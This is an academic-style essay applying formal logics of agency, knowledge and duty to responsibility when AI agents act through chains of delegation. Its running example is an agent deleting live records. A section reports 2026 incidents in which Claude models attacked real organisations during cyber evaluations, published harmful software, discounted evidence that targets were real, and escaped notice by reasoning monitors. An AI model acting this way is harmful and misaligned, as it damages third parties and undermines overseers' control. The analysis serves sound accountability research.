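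Requiring a high probability instead of a guarantee works for a single link but not for a chain. Suppose one party influences another if its choice makes the other's action at least 95% likely. If each party has exactly a 95% chance of passing the task on as intended, the chance over two links is about 90%, already below the threshold, and after fourteen links it is less than even. The party at the top of a long enough chain therefore doesn't influence what happens at the bottom, even though each party influences the next. One could instead hold each party responsible for the risk it created, as in the probabilistic version of stit, but then nobody is responsible for the loss itself.

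### Giving another party authority

Delegation gives the other party authority as well as a task. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished between having a duty and having a power, which is the ability to change what duties people have. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, express a power of a's as

◇[a]Xφ

where ◇ means "it is possible that" and φ describes who owes what to whom. In words, a has an available choice that guarantees that φ will be true at the next moment. If someone has offered to sell you a phone, for instance, you have the power to bring it about that you owe them the price and they owe you the phone. You have this power whether or not you accept the offer. Rong and Ding also prove that their logic is decidable, so in principle a program could work out whether a given claim about powers is valid.

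Standard stit can represent one party giving another a power. Whether a party has an option at a moment is the same on every history through that moment. A company can therefore see to it that an AI agent will have the power to buy cloud storage on the company's behalf, and the proof against nested stit does not apply. The company has given the agent a choice without making it for the agent, which is close to what we ordinarily mean by delegating.

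Authority can also pass down a chain. The company can authorise an agent to authorise a sub-agent to buy storage. If the sub-agent buys some, the company owes the supplier money, however many links are in between. But the power to buy doesn't include the power to authorise someone else to buy. In symbols, ◇[a]Xφ does not imply ◇[a]X◇[b]Xφ. Each further link needs its own permission, which is one reason contracts contain terms on sub-delegation.

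Rong and Ding point out two weaknesses in their formula. The choice of "next" is somewhat arbitrary, since some powers may take longer to have their effect. More seriously, ◇ stands for physical possibility, while Hohfeld distinguished the legal power to produce an effect by some act from the physical power to perform the act. They therefore suggest □G′([a]φ → Xψ) instead, which says that now and at all future times, if a does φ, then ψ will hold next. This states the legal effect of an act without saying that a can perform it. The distinction is important for AI agents because they can often do more than they are authorised to do. The agent at PocketOS was able to delete the production database, but that does not show that anybody had authorised it to.

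Neither formula quite captures authority. Both can represent a company being bound by what its AI agent did, but they don't distinguish a contract the agent was meant to sign from an accident it caused. For example, if the agent deletes customer records, the company may owe its customers compensation. Both formulas would then count the deletion as the exercise of a power, because it changed who owes what, even though nobody gave the agent authority to create that debt.

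### What the delegate is still responsible for

None of these theories supports the view of Tomašev and colleagues that delegation transfers responsibility along with the task. In Norman and Reed's logic, if x is responsible for y's being responsible for an action, then both are responsible for the action. A party that is influenced in Lorini and Sartor's sense still deliberatively sees to the result if it chooses rationally. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, agrees with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci that it makes no sense to speak of delegating moral responsibility. One can hand over a task and its duties, but moral responsibility is something that people have or deserve.

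Porter describes two situations in which a human delegate shares moral responsibility with the person who delegated the task. In the first, the delegate knowingly carries out a wrongful task. In an example from Frances Kamm, a lawyer evicts a poor tenant on a landlord's behalf, knowing that the tenant will be homeless. Kamm holds the landlord fully responsible for the consequences. Jeff McMahan replies that acting for a client doesn't make the eviction permissible, and that the lawyer could resign. Porter agrees with McMahan, concluding that the landlord and the lawyer are both responsible if the task was wrong and the lawyer was free to refuse it. In the second situation, the delegate deliberately does something outside their instructions, and so cannot plead that they were following orders.

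The agent in the running case seems to fit the second description, since nobody told it to delete live records. But Porter's conditions apply only to moral agents that act deliberately, and she argues that no existing AI system is one, although future systems might be. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, goes further and denies that a machine's operations are actions at all, because the machine does nothing until someone starts it and cannot object to being started. This seems too quick, since many employees also wait for instructions and AI agents do refuse some requests. In a chain, moreover, another AI agent starts the sub-agent, so the human who pressed the first button may be several steps removed. Calderonio himself considers a factory whose robots redesign a car because a part is missing, and thinks it may be too much to attribute the whole result to the person who pressed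 the button.

Porter is less hesitant about attributing outcomes to the humans. Her version of the maxim attributes the consequences of an autonomous system's actions to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate to it, just as if they had acted personally. This includes the users who hand over the task, the regulators who approve the system and the developers who set its limits. Merely starting something is not enough, since someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. Delegation differs because the system also takes the place of a human, with authorisation. Porter's principle makes the humans open to moral appraisal for the result, and she treats blame as a further question.

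Unlike Norman and Reed's derivation, Porter's principle applies to the lost records as well as the task. It also doesn't require that anyone guaranteed the loss or that the agent was rational. The principle is harder to apply to the sub-agent, because if the user never knew that the agent might recruit one, it is hard to argue that the user took part in the decision to delegate to it. The principle applies to such a user only if authorising an agent includes authorising whatever the agent recruits, and a user who has expressly forbidden sub-delegation can reasonably deny that.

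## Knowledge, intention and duty

A man who doesn't know that he has a dangerous contagious disease sits down next to another passenger on a train and fatally infects him. The man saw to it that the passenger was infected and could have sat elsewhere, so he meets both conditions of deliberative stit. Yet Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, holds that he committed no guilty act, because in an important sense he did not know what he was doing. To determine fault as well as agency, logicians also consider what a party knew, intended and ought to have done.

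### Acting knowingly

Epistemic stit represents a party's knowledge by the situations that the party cannot tell apart. A situation is a moment together with a history, so a party can be uncertain about the effects of its own choice as well as about the state of the world. Kᵢφ means that φ is true in every situation that i cannot distinguish from the actual one. Party i knowingly sees to it that φ if

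Kᵢ[i]φ

In words, i's choice guarantees φ in every situation consistent with what i knows. People do most things unknowingly. Broersen's example is sending an email, which has many effects the sender is unaware of.

*Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) borrows an example from a *Mission: Impossible* film. Luther and Benji must each cut a wire on a different bomb at the same moment. Which wires are safe depends on what Ethan has done to the detonators, and they have lost contact with him. Luther cuts the red wire because it is more likely to be safe, and his bomb explodes. He saw to the explosion, but he had no way of setting the bomb off knowingly. In a second version, Luther is working for the terrorists and has found out what Ethan did. He cuts the same wire, knowing that his bomb will explode,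 and it does.

Responsibility also depends on when a party knew something. *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* (Lorini, Longin and Mayor, 2014) distinguishes what a party knows before choosing, after choosing but before learning what the others chose, and after all choices are public. An investigator reading the logs has the third kind of knowledge, and may forget that the deployer didn't have it when configuring the agent. Broersen's axioms rule out knowing what others are choosing at the same moment, so a party can know about the next moment only what its own choice guarantees.

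### Grades of guilty mind

Most legal systems require a guilty mind (*mens rea*) as well as a guilty act. Broersen starts from the American Model Penal Code, which distinguishes, in decreasing order of culpability, between acting purposefully, knowingly (certain of the result), recklessly (aware of the risk) and negligently (unaware of a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed). Under strict liability, the person's state of mind is irrelevant.

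He expresses the grades as duties that differ in what counts as breaking them. Let φ be the required result and V the statement that a violation has occurred. Each duty has the form

□(condition → [i]V)

In words, whichever choice i makes, if it meets the condition then i brings about a violation.

| Grade | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | ¬[i]φ | i does not guarantee the required result |
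| Strict liability, weaker version | [i]¬φ | i guarantees the opposite |
| Recklessness | ¬Kᵢ[i]φ | i does not knowingly guarantee the required result |
| Between recklessness and knowledge | Kᵢ¬[i]φ | i knows that it is not guaranteeing the required result |
| Knowledge | Kᵢ[i]¬φ | i knowingly guarantees the opposite |

In all five, ignorance of the duty itself is no excuse. Broersen represents parties who know their duty by replacing [i]V with Kᵢ[i]V in the three conditions that mention knowledge. A party who breaks the duty then does so knowingly.

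The recklessness condition is too broad. The man on the train meets it because he did not knowingly keep his neighbour healthy. Someone who unknowingly keeps the records safe also meets the condition, even though that person complies with strict liability. This makes recklessness a stricter standard than strict liability, which reverses their order in law.

Broersen's logic assumes that anyone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. A party that isn't sure its choice is safe is then always aware of being unsure, so the logic cannot represent someone to whom the risk never occurred. The law calls such a person negligent instead of reckless. Broersen has no separate formula for negligence and treats it as a form of strict liability, with room for argument about what a normal person could foresee.

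### What the developer, deployer and user had to know

Suppose again that the AI agent in the running case is a mechanism. If the grades have their ordinary legal sense, the three humans would have needed the following knowledge to be at fault for the loss.

| Party | Knowingly | Recklessly | Negligently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Impossible, since leaving out the training did not guarantee the loss | Knew that the agent might delete live data and that some deployments would not catch it | Did not know, but reasonable testing would have revealed it |
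| Deployer | Knew that the agent would attempt the deletion | Knew that it might | Never considered it, but a reasonable deployer would have |
| User | Knew that the agent would attempt the deletion and that they would approve it | Knew that it might, and that they approve prompts unread | Never considered it, but a reasonable user would have |

The deployer and the user both need to know how the agent will behave, and the developer is best placed to know that. The deployer does not need to know the user's habits, because without an approval step the records are lost whatever those habits are, and the user does not need to know whether the step is on.

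If the agent is modelled as a chooser and everyone chooses at once, neither human can knowingly bring about the loss, because neither can know what the agent is choosing. If the agent is modelled as a chance process, like a loaded die, no human choice guarantees the loss, so even a deployer who hopes for it is at most reckless. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, treat raising the probability of harm as a ground for responsibility separate from causing it. They assign no probabilities to other parties' choices, partly because doing so would allow unwanted excuses. With such probabilities, a user could offer the excuse that the deployer would probably have switched on the approval step.

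### Making it happen and letting it happen

Lorini, Longin and Mayor also distinguish active from passive responsibility. As *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) explains, active responsibility is making something happen, in the sense of deliberative stit, and passive responsibility is letting it happen. To test for the latter, one holds everyone else's choices fixed and asks whether the party could have prevented the result. In symbols, i is passively responsible for φ if

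φ ∧ ¬[everyone except i]φ

In words, φ occurred, but the others' choices did not guarantee it.

In the running case, the deployer and the user are each actively but not passively responsible. The user was careless, so an approval step would not have saved the records. That step was missing, so a careful user would not have saved them either. The developer is only passively responsible, because the training would have prevented the loss.

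*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) combines the active and passive forms with knowledge and intention. Iᵢφ means i intends φ, and ◇ again stands for possibility.

| Kind of responsibility | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, active | [i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | i brought φ about and could have prevented it |
| Causal, passive | φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | φ happened and i could have prevented it |
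| Informational, active | Kᵢ[i]φ ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ | i knowingly brought φ about and could have knowingly prevented it |
| Informational, passive | φ ∧ Kᵢ¬[i]¬φ ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ | φ happened, i knowingly refrained from preventing it, and i could have knowingly prevented it |
| Motivational, active | Kᵢ[i]φ ∧ Iᵢ[i]φ ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ | as informational, and i intended to bring φ about |
| Motivational, passive | φ ∧ Kᵢ¬[i]¬φ ∧ Iᵢ¬[i]¬φ ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ | as informational, and i intended to refrain |

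"Could have prevented it" is more demanding here than in deliberative stit, because the party must have had a choice that guaranteed the opposite result, whatever the others did. Neither the deployer nor the user had such a choice, because each safeguard works only if the other is in place. So a deployer who knew exactly what the agent would do, and switched off the approval step to lose the records, is not responsible in any of the six senses. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that his conditions are lenient on blameworthy parties, but they are surely too lenient in this case.

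An earlier version in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) omits the requirement. It counts the malicious deployer as responsible, but it also makes everybody, including the office cleaner, passively responsible in the causal sense for everything they don't prevent. It requires only intention for motivational responsibility, whereas the 2023 version also requires knowledge.

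### What a party ought to have done

In these logics, blame for a result requires a duty as well as responsibility. Duties are derived from the values of the possible histories. A party objectively ought to see to it that φ if all its best choices guarantee φ. It subjectively ought to do so if φ follows from all the choices that are best as far as it can tell. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) gives the example of doctors who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but have an excuse if they do not know how.

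Suppose only the records matter. The developer's best choice was to include the safety training, which on the mechanism reading would have guaranteed that the records survived. The developer therefore objectively ought to have seen to it that they survived. The deployer ought to have switched on the approval step, since doing so is never worse than leaving it off and sometimes better. But the deployer had no duty to see to it that the records survived, because it could not have guaranteed this on its own.

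The deployer's subjective duty disappears more easily. If the deployer thinks the agent may be harmless, and that approvals would then only slow down the work, switching them on is no longer best in every situation it considers possible. A small delay in one situation is therefore enough to remove the duty, even if approvals would prevent a disaster in another. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds a duty that depends on how likely the party thinks each situation is. Under this duty, the deployer should switch approvals on if the expected harm they would prevent outweighs the delay.

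Ramírez Abarca ranks blame by the party's duty and state of mind. Blame is greatest when the party had both an objective and a subjective duty, smaller when the duty was only subjective, and smaller still when it was only objective. Within each level, blame is low for an unknowing contribution, higher for a knowing one, and highest for one that was also intentional.

### When no one has all the ingredients

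In a chain of delegation, the action, the knowledge and the duty can belong to different parties. In a variant of the running case, the user reads prompts carefully (U = 1) but never sees one, because the approval step is off. The developer has found in testing that the agent sometimes deletes live records, but has told nobody. The company's written policy makes the user responsible for protecting the records.

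| Party | Saw to the loss | Knew about the problem | Had the assigned duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | Yes | No |
| Deployer | Yes | No | No |
| User | No | No | Yes |

Nobody meets a definition of fault that requires all three. Even the user's duty is doubtful, because the user had no opportunity to reject the deletion. If duties are derived from the values of outcomes, the deployer has an objective duty to switch on approvals, whatever the policy says, but still lacks the required knowledge.

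One could pool what the parties knew and call the group at fault, but this blames the group without blaming any member. It is better to look for an earlier result for which one party has all three ingredients. Here, the developer knowingly saw to it that this deployer received no warning from it, so it has all three for that result if it had a duty to warn deployers.

### The 2026 test-environment incidents

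Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident. In each test, a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. An outside partner had built the environment, and a misconfiguration gave the models internet access even though the prompts stated that they had none. No prompt specified which systems were in scope.

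The first three incidents, which Anthropic analysed in depth, fit different grades of fault, if the grades apply to models at all. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. This resembles knowing the facts without knowing the duty. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Still, it had almost never questioned its assumption, and Anthropic calls its conduct reckless.

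An unreleased research model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped, though it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. Its earlier mistake looks more like negligence, because the model treated 31% of the evidence from its tests as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy, shown the same evidence piece by piece, put the figure at 66%.

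Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest of the three to classify. It published harmful software in a public repository and got into a real security company's database, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic now says that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the evidence to be from real systems, whereas the model judged about 1% to be real during the incident. This comparison is a little like the law's reasonable-person test, although the copies saw each item without the surrounding context.

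The reruns suggest recklessness. When Mythos 5 was given stronger evidence of a real system just before it committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from continuing by that route, which counts against the view that it knew all along that the target was real.

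Under belief-based duties, a party that discounts evidence of danger weakens its own duty to stop. When researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5%, and when they asked why it was then proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. Suppose completing the exercise has some value in a simulation and none if the target is real. At 5%, proceeding has positive expected value if the harm to a real target would be less than 19 times that value. At 1%, the limit rises to 99 times. The lower estimate therefore makes the attack easier to justify, whether or not the estimate is reasonable. To count the biased reasoning itself as a fault, we need a duty to weigh evidence properly.

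The humans in this chain had duties but apparently lacked the knowledge. The partner had built the environment, and Anthropic was deliberately running the models without their usual safeguards, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms. Anthropic found the first three incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and identified the fourth only later. The models had the evidence but, if Porter and colleagues are right about AI systems, no duties. More monitoring would not necessarily have given the humans the missing knowledge. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitors to treat the environment as simulated.

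### What counts as a model's knowledge?

Strict liability and the causal definitions apply to any party with choices, whatever it knows. Epistemic stit defines knowledge by which situations a party can tell apart, so it does not require consciousness. Researchers can test which situations an AI model can tell apart by changing the evidence it receives and observing what it does. *Interpretation STIT Logic*, a Utrecht thesis, replaces knowledge with an operator for "acting as if" something holds, which suits such experiments well.

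Intention is harder to assess. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned exercises, which suggests that they did not aim to harm real companies. But Ramírez Abarca's logic does not separate aims from side effects well, because in it a party intends everything that follows logically from what it intends, as well as everything it knows to be true regardless of what it chooses.

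The main objection to attributing knowledge to a model is that different ways of measuring it give conflicting results. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when researchers described the question as a private note. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these a tool for interpreting its internal activity indicated that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false explanations. Memory is another problem, because Broersen assumes that parties remember what they knowingly did. A reminder of the exercise's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

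People also forget, rationalise and answer differently in private, yet courts still decide what they knew. Broersen himself describes perfect recall as an idealisation. Inconsistency is therefore a weak reason to deny that a model knows anything, but a better reason to doubt that any one of these measurements can establish what it knows, particularly when rewording a question changes the answer.

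Responsibility may require less than knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, philosophers usually discuss awareness or true belief instead, partly because someone who believes an act is wrong is not excused just because the belief falls short of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describes a dispute about whether responsibility requires awareness at all. If it does not, we can ask what the evidence supported and how a competent system would have responded, without deciding what Mythos 5 believed. This standard seems the most workable of the grades for AI models, but it presupposes a duty of care, and whether a machine can have one depends on whether it can be a moral agent.

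## Responsibility for what one could have prevented

Parties that did not bring about a harm can still be responsible for it because they could have prevented it. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer is a clear case. Philosophers usually start from the principle of alternative possibilities, which Harry Frankfurt named in 1969. According to this principle, people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have acted differently.

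Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, call a party counterfactually responsible for an outcome if it occurred and the party had, at some point beforehand, a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. They illustrate this with the two-person rule for launching American Minuteman missiles. The President must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same time. The keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer cannot turn both. If the missiles are launched, the President and both officers are counterfactually responsible, since each could have prevented the launch alone.

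When all parties choose once and at the same time, this kind of responsibility is the same as passive causal responsibility in Ramírez Abarca's logic. The two differ when the parties act in turn, since a party can then be responsible because it didn't take an option it had early on.

### Frankfurt's objection

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, present the principle as Frankfurt's definition of responsibility, but Frankfurt stated it in order to argue that it is false. In his example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would make him do it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does not intervene. Jones could not have avoided doing it, yet he seems fully responsible. Frankfurt concluded that being unable to do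 otherwise excuses people only if it is the sole reason they acted.

The objection also applies to AI agents. Suppose a deployer leaves the approval step off to save time. Unknown to the deployer, the cloud host would have switched the step off within a minute if the deployer had turned it on. The deployer could not have kept the safeguard in place, but the host never had to act, and the deployer's reasons had nothing to do with the host.

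This objection applies even more strongly to counterfactual responsibility than to the original principle. Black was certain to step in, whereas a party escapes counterfactual responsibility if somebody else merely *might* have produced the same outcome.

One reply is to describe the outcome more narrowly. Jones could not have avoided the act, but he could have avoided doing it of his own accord. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes*, make a similar point about an assembly line where any worker can ruin the product and the first one does. The first worker is not counterfactually responsible for the product being ruined, since a later worker might have ruined it anyway, but is responsible for having ruined it personally. In the same way, a deployer is counterfactually responsible for the approval step being off even if it is not responsible for the loss.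 Although this is true, the customers want someone to answer for the loss of their records.

### The board and the governor

In many US states, a death row prisoner can receive clemency only if both the state's clemency board and its governor support it. Jiang and Naumov use this rule to distinguish counterfactual responsibility from stit.

| | Governor grants clemency | Governor refuses |
|---|---|---|
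| **Board supports clemency** | Prisoner lives | Prisoner dies |
| **Board does not** | Prisoner dies | Prisoner dies |

Suppose the board and the governor both refuse, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. Each of them guaranteed the execution, so in stit logic each saw to it. But support from one has no effect without support from the other, so neither could have prevented the execution alone, and neither is counterfactually responsible for it.

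This is a structural gap, an outcome for which no single party is responsible because of how the parties divide the decision. The opposite problem is diffusion, in which several parties are each responsible, as after a missile launch. Having more people to blame may not increase accountability, because, as Jiang and Naumov point out, the parties may blame each other, or each may leave it to the others to intervene.

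A common way to close a gap is to make the parties act in a known order. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men. The organisers disqualify the team unless Ann and at least one of the men wear the same colour. If all three choose at once and their colours all differ, nobody is responsible, since nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, both men can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible if nobody matches her. The right order can therefore remove a gap without creating diffusion. But no order can remove diffusion that exists when everyone chooses at once, because a party that could guarantee a good outcome without knowing the others' choices can still do so when it knows them.

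In practice, the clemency board decides before the governor, but this order only sometimes makes someone responsible when clemency is denied. If the board supports the petition and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible. If the board refuses, nobody is responsible, because the board could not have guaranteed the governor's support and the governor cannot overrule the board.

### Who could have saved the records?

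The deployer and the user in the running case are in the same position as the board and the governor, because neither one's safeguard works without the other's. The table shows who is counterfactually responsible for the loss, assuming that the deployer configures the agent first and the user can see the setting.

| How the model treats the AI agent | Approval off, prompts unread (what happened) | Approval on, prompts unread |
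|---|---|---|
| Mechanism, with the developer's choice included | Developer | Developer and user |
| Mechanism, already shipped without the training | Nobody | User |
| Chooser that can bear responsibility | Agent | Agent and user |
| Chooser that cannot bear responsibility, or loaded die | Nobody | User |

Under the mechanism reading, the developer alone is responsible for what happened if the model includes the developer's choice. The stit analysis gives the reverse verdict.

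On the chooser reading, the agent could have prevented the loss by itself, but none of the three humans could. If AI agents cannot bear responsibility, then no one is responsible in this sense. Naumov and Tao note that writers use "responsibility gap" both for cases like this, where the natural bearer of responsibility is not a moral agent, and for gaps that come from the way a group decides. Both apply here, since the agent's lack of moral agency would matter much less if one of the humans could also have prevented the loss alone.

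When approvals are on, the user can prevent the outcome and is therefore responsible for it. The deployer is not responsible, because the deployer could not make anyone read the approval prompts. No other human is responsible either, unless the agent is a mechanism and the model includes the developer's choice.

The definition of counterfactual responsibility is too lenient on the developer when the agent's behaviour is a matter of chance. Suppose that safety training would have cut the probability of an attempted deletion from one in ten to one in a billion. The training would still not have guaranteed that the loss was avoided, so a developer that omitted the training is not counterfactually responsible for the loss. No developer of a language model can guarantee that the probability is zero, so on this definition none is ever responsible for failing to train a model safely.

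A more lenient test asks whether the party did the most it could. Jiang and Naumov explain in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) that Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, as well as Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte, interpret "could have done otherwise" as not having taken the most effective action against the outcome. They were studying committees that judge an option by several criteria, where hardly any member can guarantee an outcome. For example, three managers may each think that an agent fails one of three safety tests, but a different test for each manager. The majority then finds that the agent passes every test, and the company releases a product that all three thought unsafe. In the running case, the developer, the deployer and the user each failed to take the most effective action available, so this test closes the responsibility gap by making all of them responsible, but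 it also diffuses responsibility among them.

### When is somebody always responsible?

Naumov and Tao ask which ways of making a yes-or-no decision leave no responsibility gap. In their example, a dean can decide a question personally or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member is responsible for the result, since one vote cannot guarantee a majority either way. But the dean is responsible whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have decided the opposite at the start.

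They call a party a dictator at a given point if it can secure either outcome from there. A mechanism is an "elected dictatorship" if every path through it contains a point where some party is a dictator. Different paths may have different dictators, and a dictator need not use the power, as when the dean hands the question over. They prove that, with perfect information, a mechanism has no gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

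If somebody on the path could have secured either outcome, that party could have prevented whichever one occurred. The converse is harder to prove. Suppose that for every possible outcome, somebody is responsible, and take any path.

1. Somebody is responsible for the outcome at the end of this path, so at some point on it somebody could have secured a particular outcome. Go to the earliest such point, and suppose that party *a* can secure "yes" there.
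2. Suppose, for contradiction, that *a* cannot also secure "no". Let *a* play its winning strategy for "yes" from then on. Since *a* cannot force a "no", the others can choose so that *a* never gains the power to do so. The result is "yes".
3. Nobody could have prevented this "yes" from that point on. Party *a* never had the power, and no other party can be able to secure "no" while *a* is able to secure "yes".
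4. Somebody is nevertheless responsible for it, so somebody could have secured "no" at an earlier point. But we started from the earliest point at which anyone could secure anything.

So *a* must have been a dictator. The theorem depends on there being only two outcomes. Suppose a deployer narrows three possible models down to two, and the user picks one. The user can avoid any particular model, so somebody is responsible for every result, but nobody can ever secure whichever of the three they like.

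The theorem's condition is stricter than necessary for someone worried about harm, because a gap exists under it whenever nobody is responsible for an outcome, even a good one. If only bad outcomes matter, it follows from the definition that there is no gap as long as every path to a bad outcome contains a point at which some party could have guaranteed a good one. That party needs only a veto, not the power to cause the harm as well.

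The two-person rule shows the difference. It has no dictator, because the President cannot make the officers turn their keys and neither officer can launch alone. If the launch is the only bad outcome, there is still no gap, since each of the three people has a veto. If the bad outcome is a failure to retaliate, there is a gap because nobody can guarantee the launch, and a veto would not help. In the running case, an agent that can choose and can bear responsibility has a veto over every loss. When both safeguards work, nobody is responsible for the survival of the records, but this does not harm the customers.

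### Knowing how to prevent it

All of this assumes that each party knows what has happened so far. Naumov and Tao illustrate what changes without that knowledge using the example of drawing straws, which settled a tied county council election in England in 2017. Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. Picking the other straw would have prevented the result he got, but it would be absurd to hold him responsible for not picking it. In such cases a party is responsible only if it knew a strategy that would have prevented the outcome, which again means a strategy that works in every situation the party cannot rule out.

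An AI agent that cannot tell whether some files are live usually has an option that Bob lacks, which is to delete nothing. That keeps the records safe from it whether or not the files are live, so the agent knows how to prevent the loss. Ignorance is an excuse only when no option is known to be safe, for instance if the agent has to overwrite one of two folders and cannot find out which is live.

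The user's position is different. Suppose the approval step is on, but the user cannot see the setting when deciding whether to read prompts carefully. Reading them would have saved the records, but the user didn't know that, because the step might have been off and reading would then have achieved nothing. On this definition, the user is therefore not responsible. This is surely too generous. Reading the prompts was the best policy whatever the setting, and a careless user should not escape responsibility because reading might have been useless. Once a prompt appears, the user knows that the step is on and no longer has this excuse.

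Naumov and Tao also allow for parties that forget. A court may tell a jury to ignore some of the evidence, and an AI agent may forget the beginning of a long job when its context fills up. They count a party as knowing how to prevent an outcome if it can foresee that it will be confused for a while, that nothing it does during that time can make the outcome unpreventable, and that it will know what to do afterwards.

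With imperfect information, having no gap is no longer equivalent to being an elected dictatorship. If every path has a point at which somebody *knows how* to secure either outcome, there is still no gap, for the same reason as before. The converse fails, although if there is no gap, every path still has a point at which somebody knows how to secure one outcome and is *able* to secure the other, perhaps without knowing how. This weaker condition does not guarantee that there is no gap. Suppose Bob may also withdraw from the election instead of drawing a straw. He then knows how to lose, and he is able to win if he happens to pick the right straw. If he picks the wrong one, nobody knew how to prevent his defeat.

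### Who answers for the gap?

An obvious way to close a gap is to count stit responsibility as well, so that the board is responsible for the execution it guaranteed. Shi and Naumov adapt stit to decisions made in several steps. They define a party as responsible for seeing to an outcome if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, never lost that ability, and took the step that made the outcome inevitable. They prove that with two parties and perfect information, somebody is then always responsible, either for seeing to the outcome or for what they could have prevented. This holds because at every point either one party can secure the outcome or the other can prevent it. If the party that made the outcome inevitable could guarantee it all along, that party saw to it, and otherwise the other party could have prevented it at some point.

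With three parties this can fail, as Shi and Naumov show with a real case. A court in Montana sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years in prison in 1984 for the murder of Kim Nees. By 2014 there were serious doubts about the case. The governor supported clemency, but the board had made clear that it would refuse. In December, legislators introduced a bill that would let the governor grant clemency without the board. Suppose that the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused clemency. Neither the governor nor anybody else could have guaranteed Beach's release. The board also would not have been responsible for seeing to it that he stayed in prison, because it could not have guaranteed this at the start, when the legislature might still have passed the bill.

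The running case has a similar problem if we model the agent as a chooser or a loaded die. In both models, no human guaranteed the loss, so counting stit responsibility as well still leaves a responsibility gap among the humans.

Shi and Naumov therefore ask who is responsible for the gap itself. In the imagined version of Beach's case, the legislature could have avoided the gap by passing the bill, since the governor would then have been responsible for any refusal. This is higher-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that no one is responsible for the outcome. In Jiang and Naumov's everyday example, a conference reviewer who fails to review an assigned paper is responsible for the missing review. If the chair never assigned the paper, no reviewer is responsible, but the chair is responsible for that gap.

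In the clemency pattern, the first mover is responsible for the responsibility gap. If the board had supported the petition, the governor would have been responsible for any execution, so the board could have made sure that somebody was responsible. In the running case, the deployer moves first. If it had switched on the approval step, the user could have rejected the deletion and would have been responsible for any loss. By leaving the step off, the deployer made it possible for the company to lose the records with no human responsible. If the user's habit had come first and the deployer had known about it, the user would be responsible for the gap instead.

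There may also be nobody responsible for the gap, which raises the question of who is responsible for this second gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that this regress ends. If *n* parties each act once, in a known order, and a good outcome was possible at the start, then for every bad outcome somebody is responsible at order *n* or lower. To see why, take any course of action that would have ended well and find the first party to depart from it. Had that party stayed on course, either things would have ended well or, by the same argument applied to the shorter chain after it, some later party would have been responsible at a lower order. The party that departed could therefore have prevented a bad outcome for which nobody was responsible at a lower order. If such an outcome occurred, that party is responsible for the lack of a responsible party at a lower order.

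This result is attractive for long chains of delegation, but responsibility for a gap is a poor substitute for responsibility for the harm. The deployer's real fault was removing a safeguard, which would have been a fault even if someone else could have been blamed. Customers would be no better off if the deployer had switched on approvals knowing that the user never reads them, yet the deployer would then have fully discharged its higher-order responsibility.

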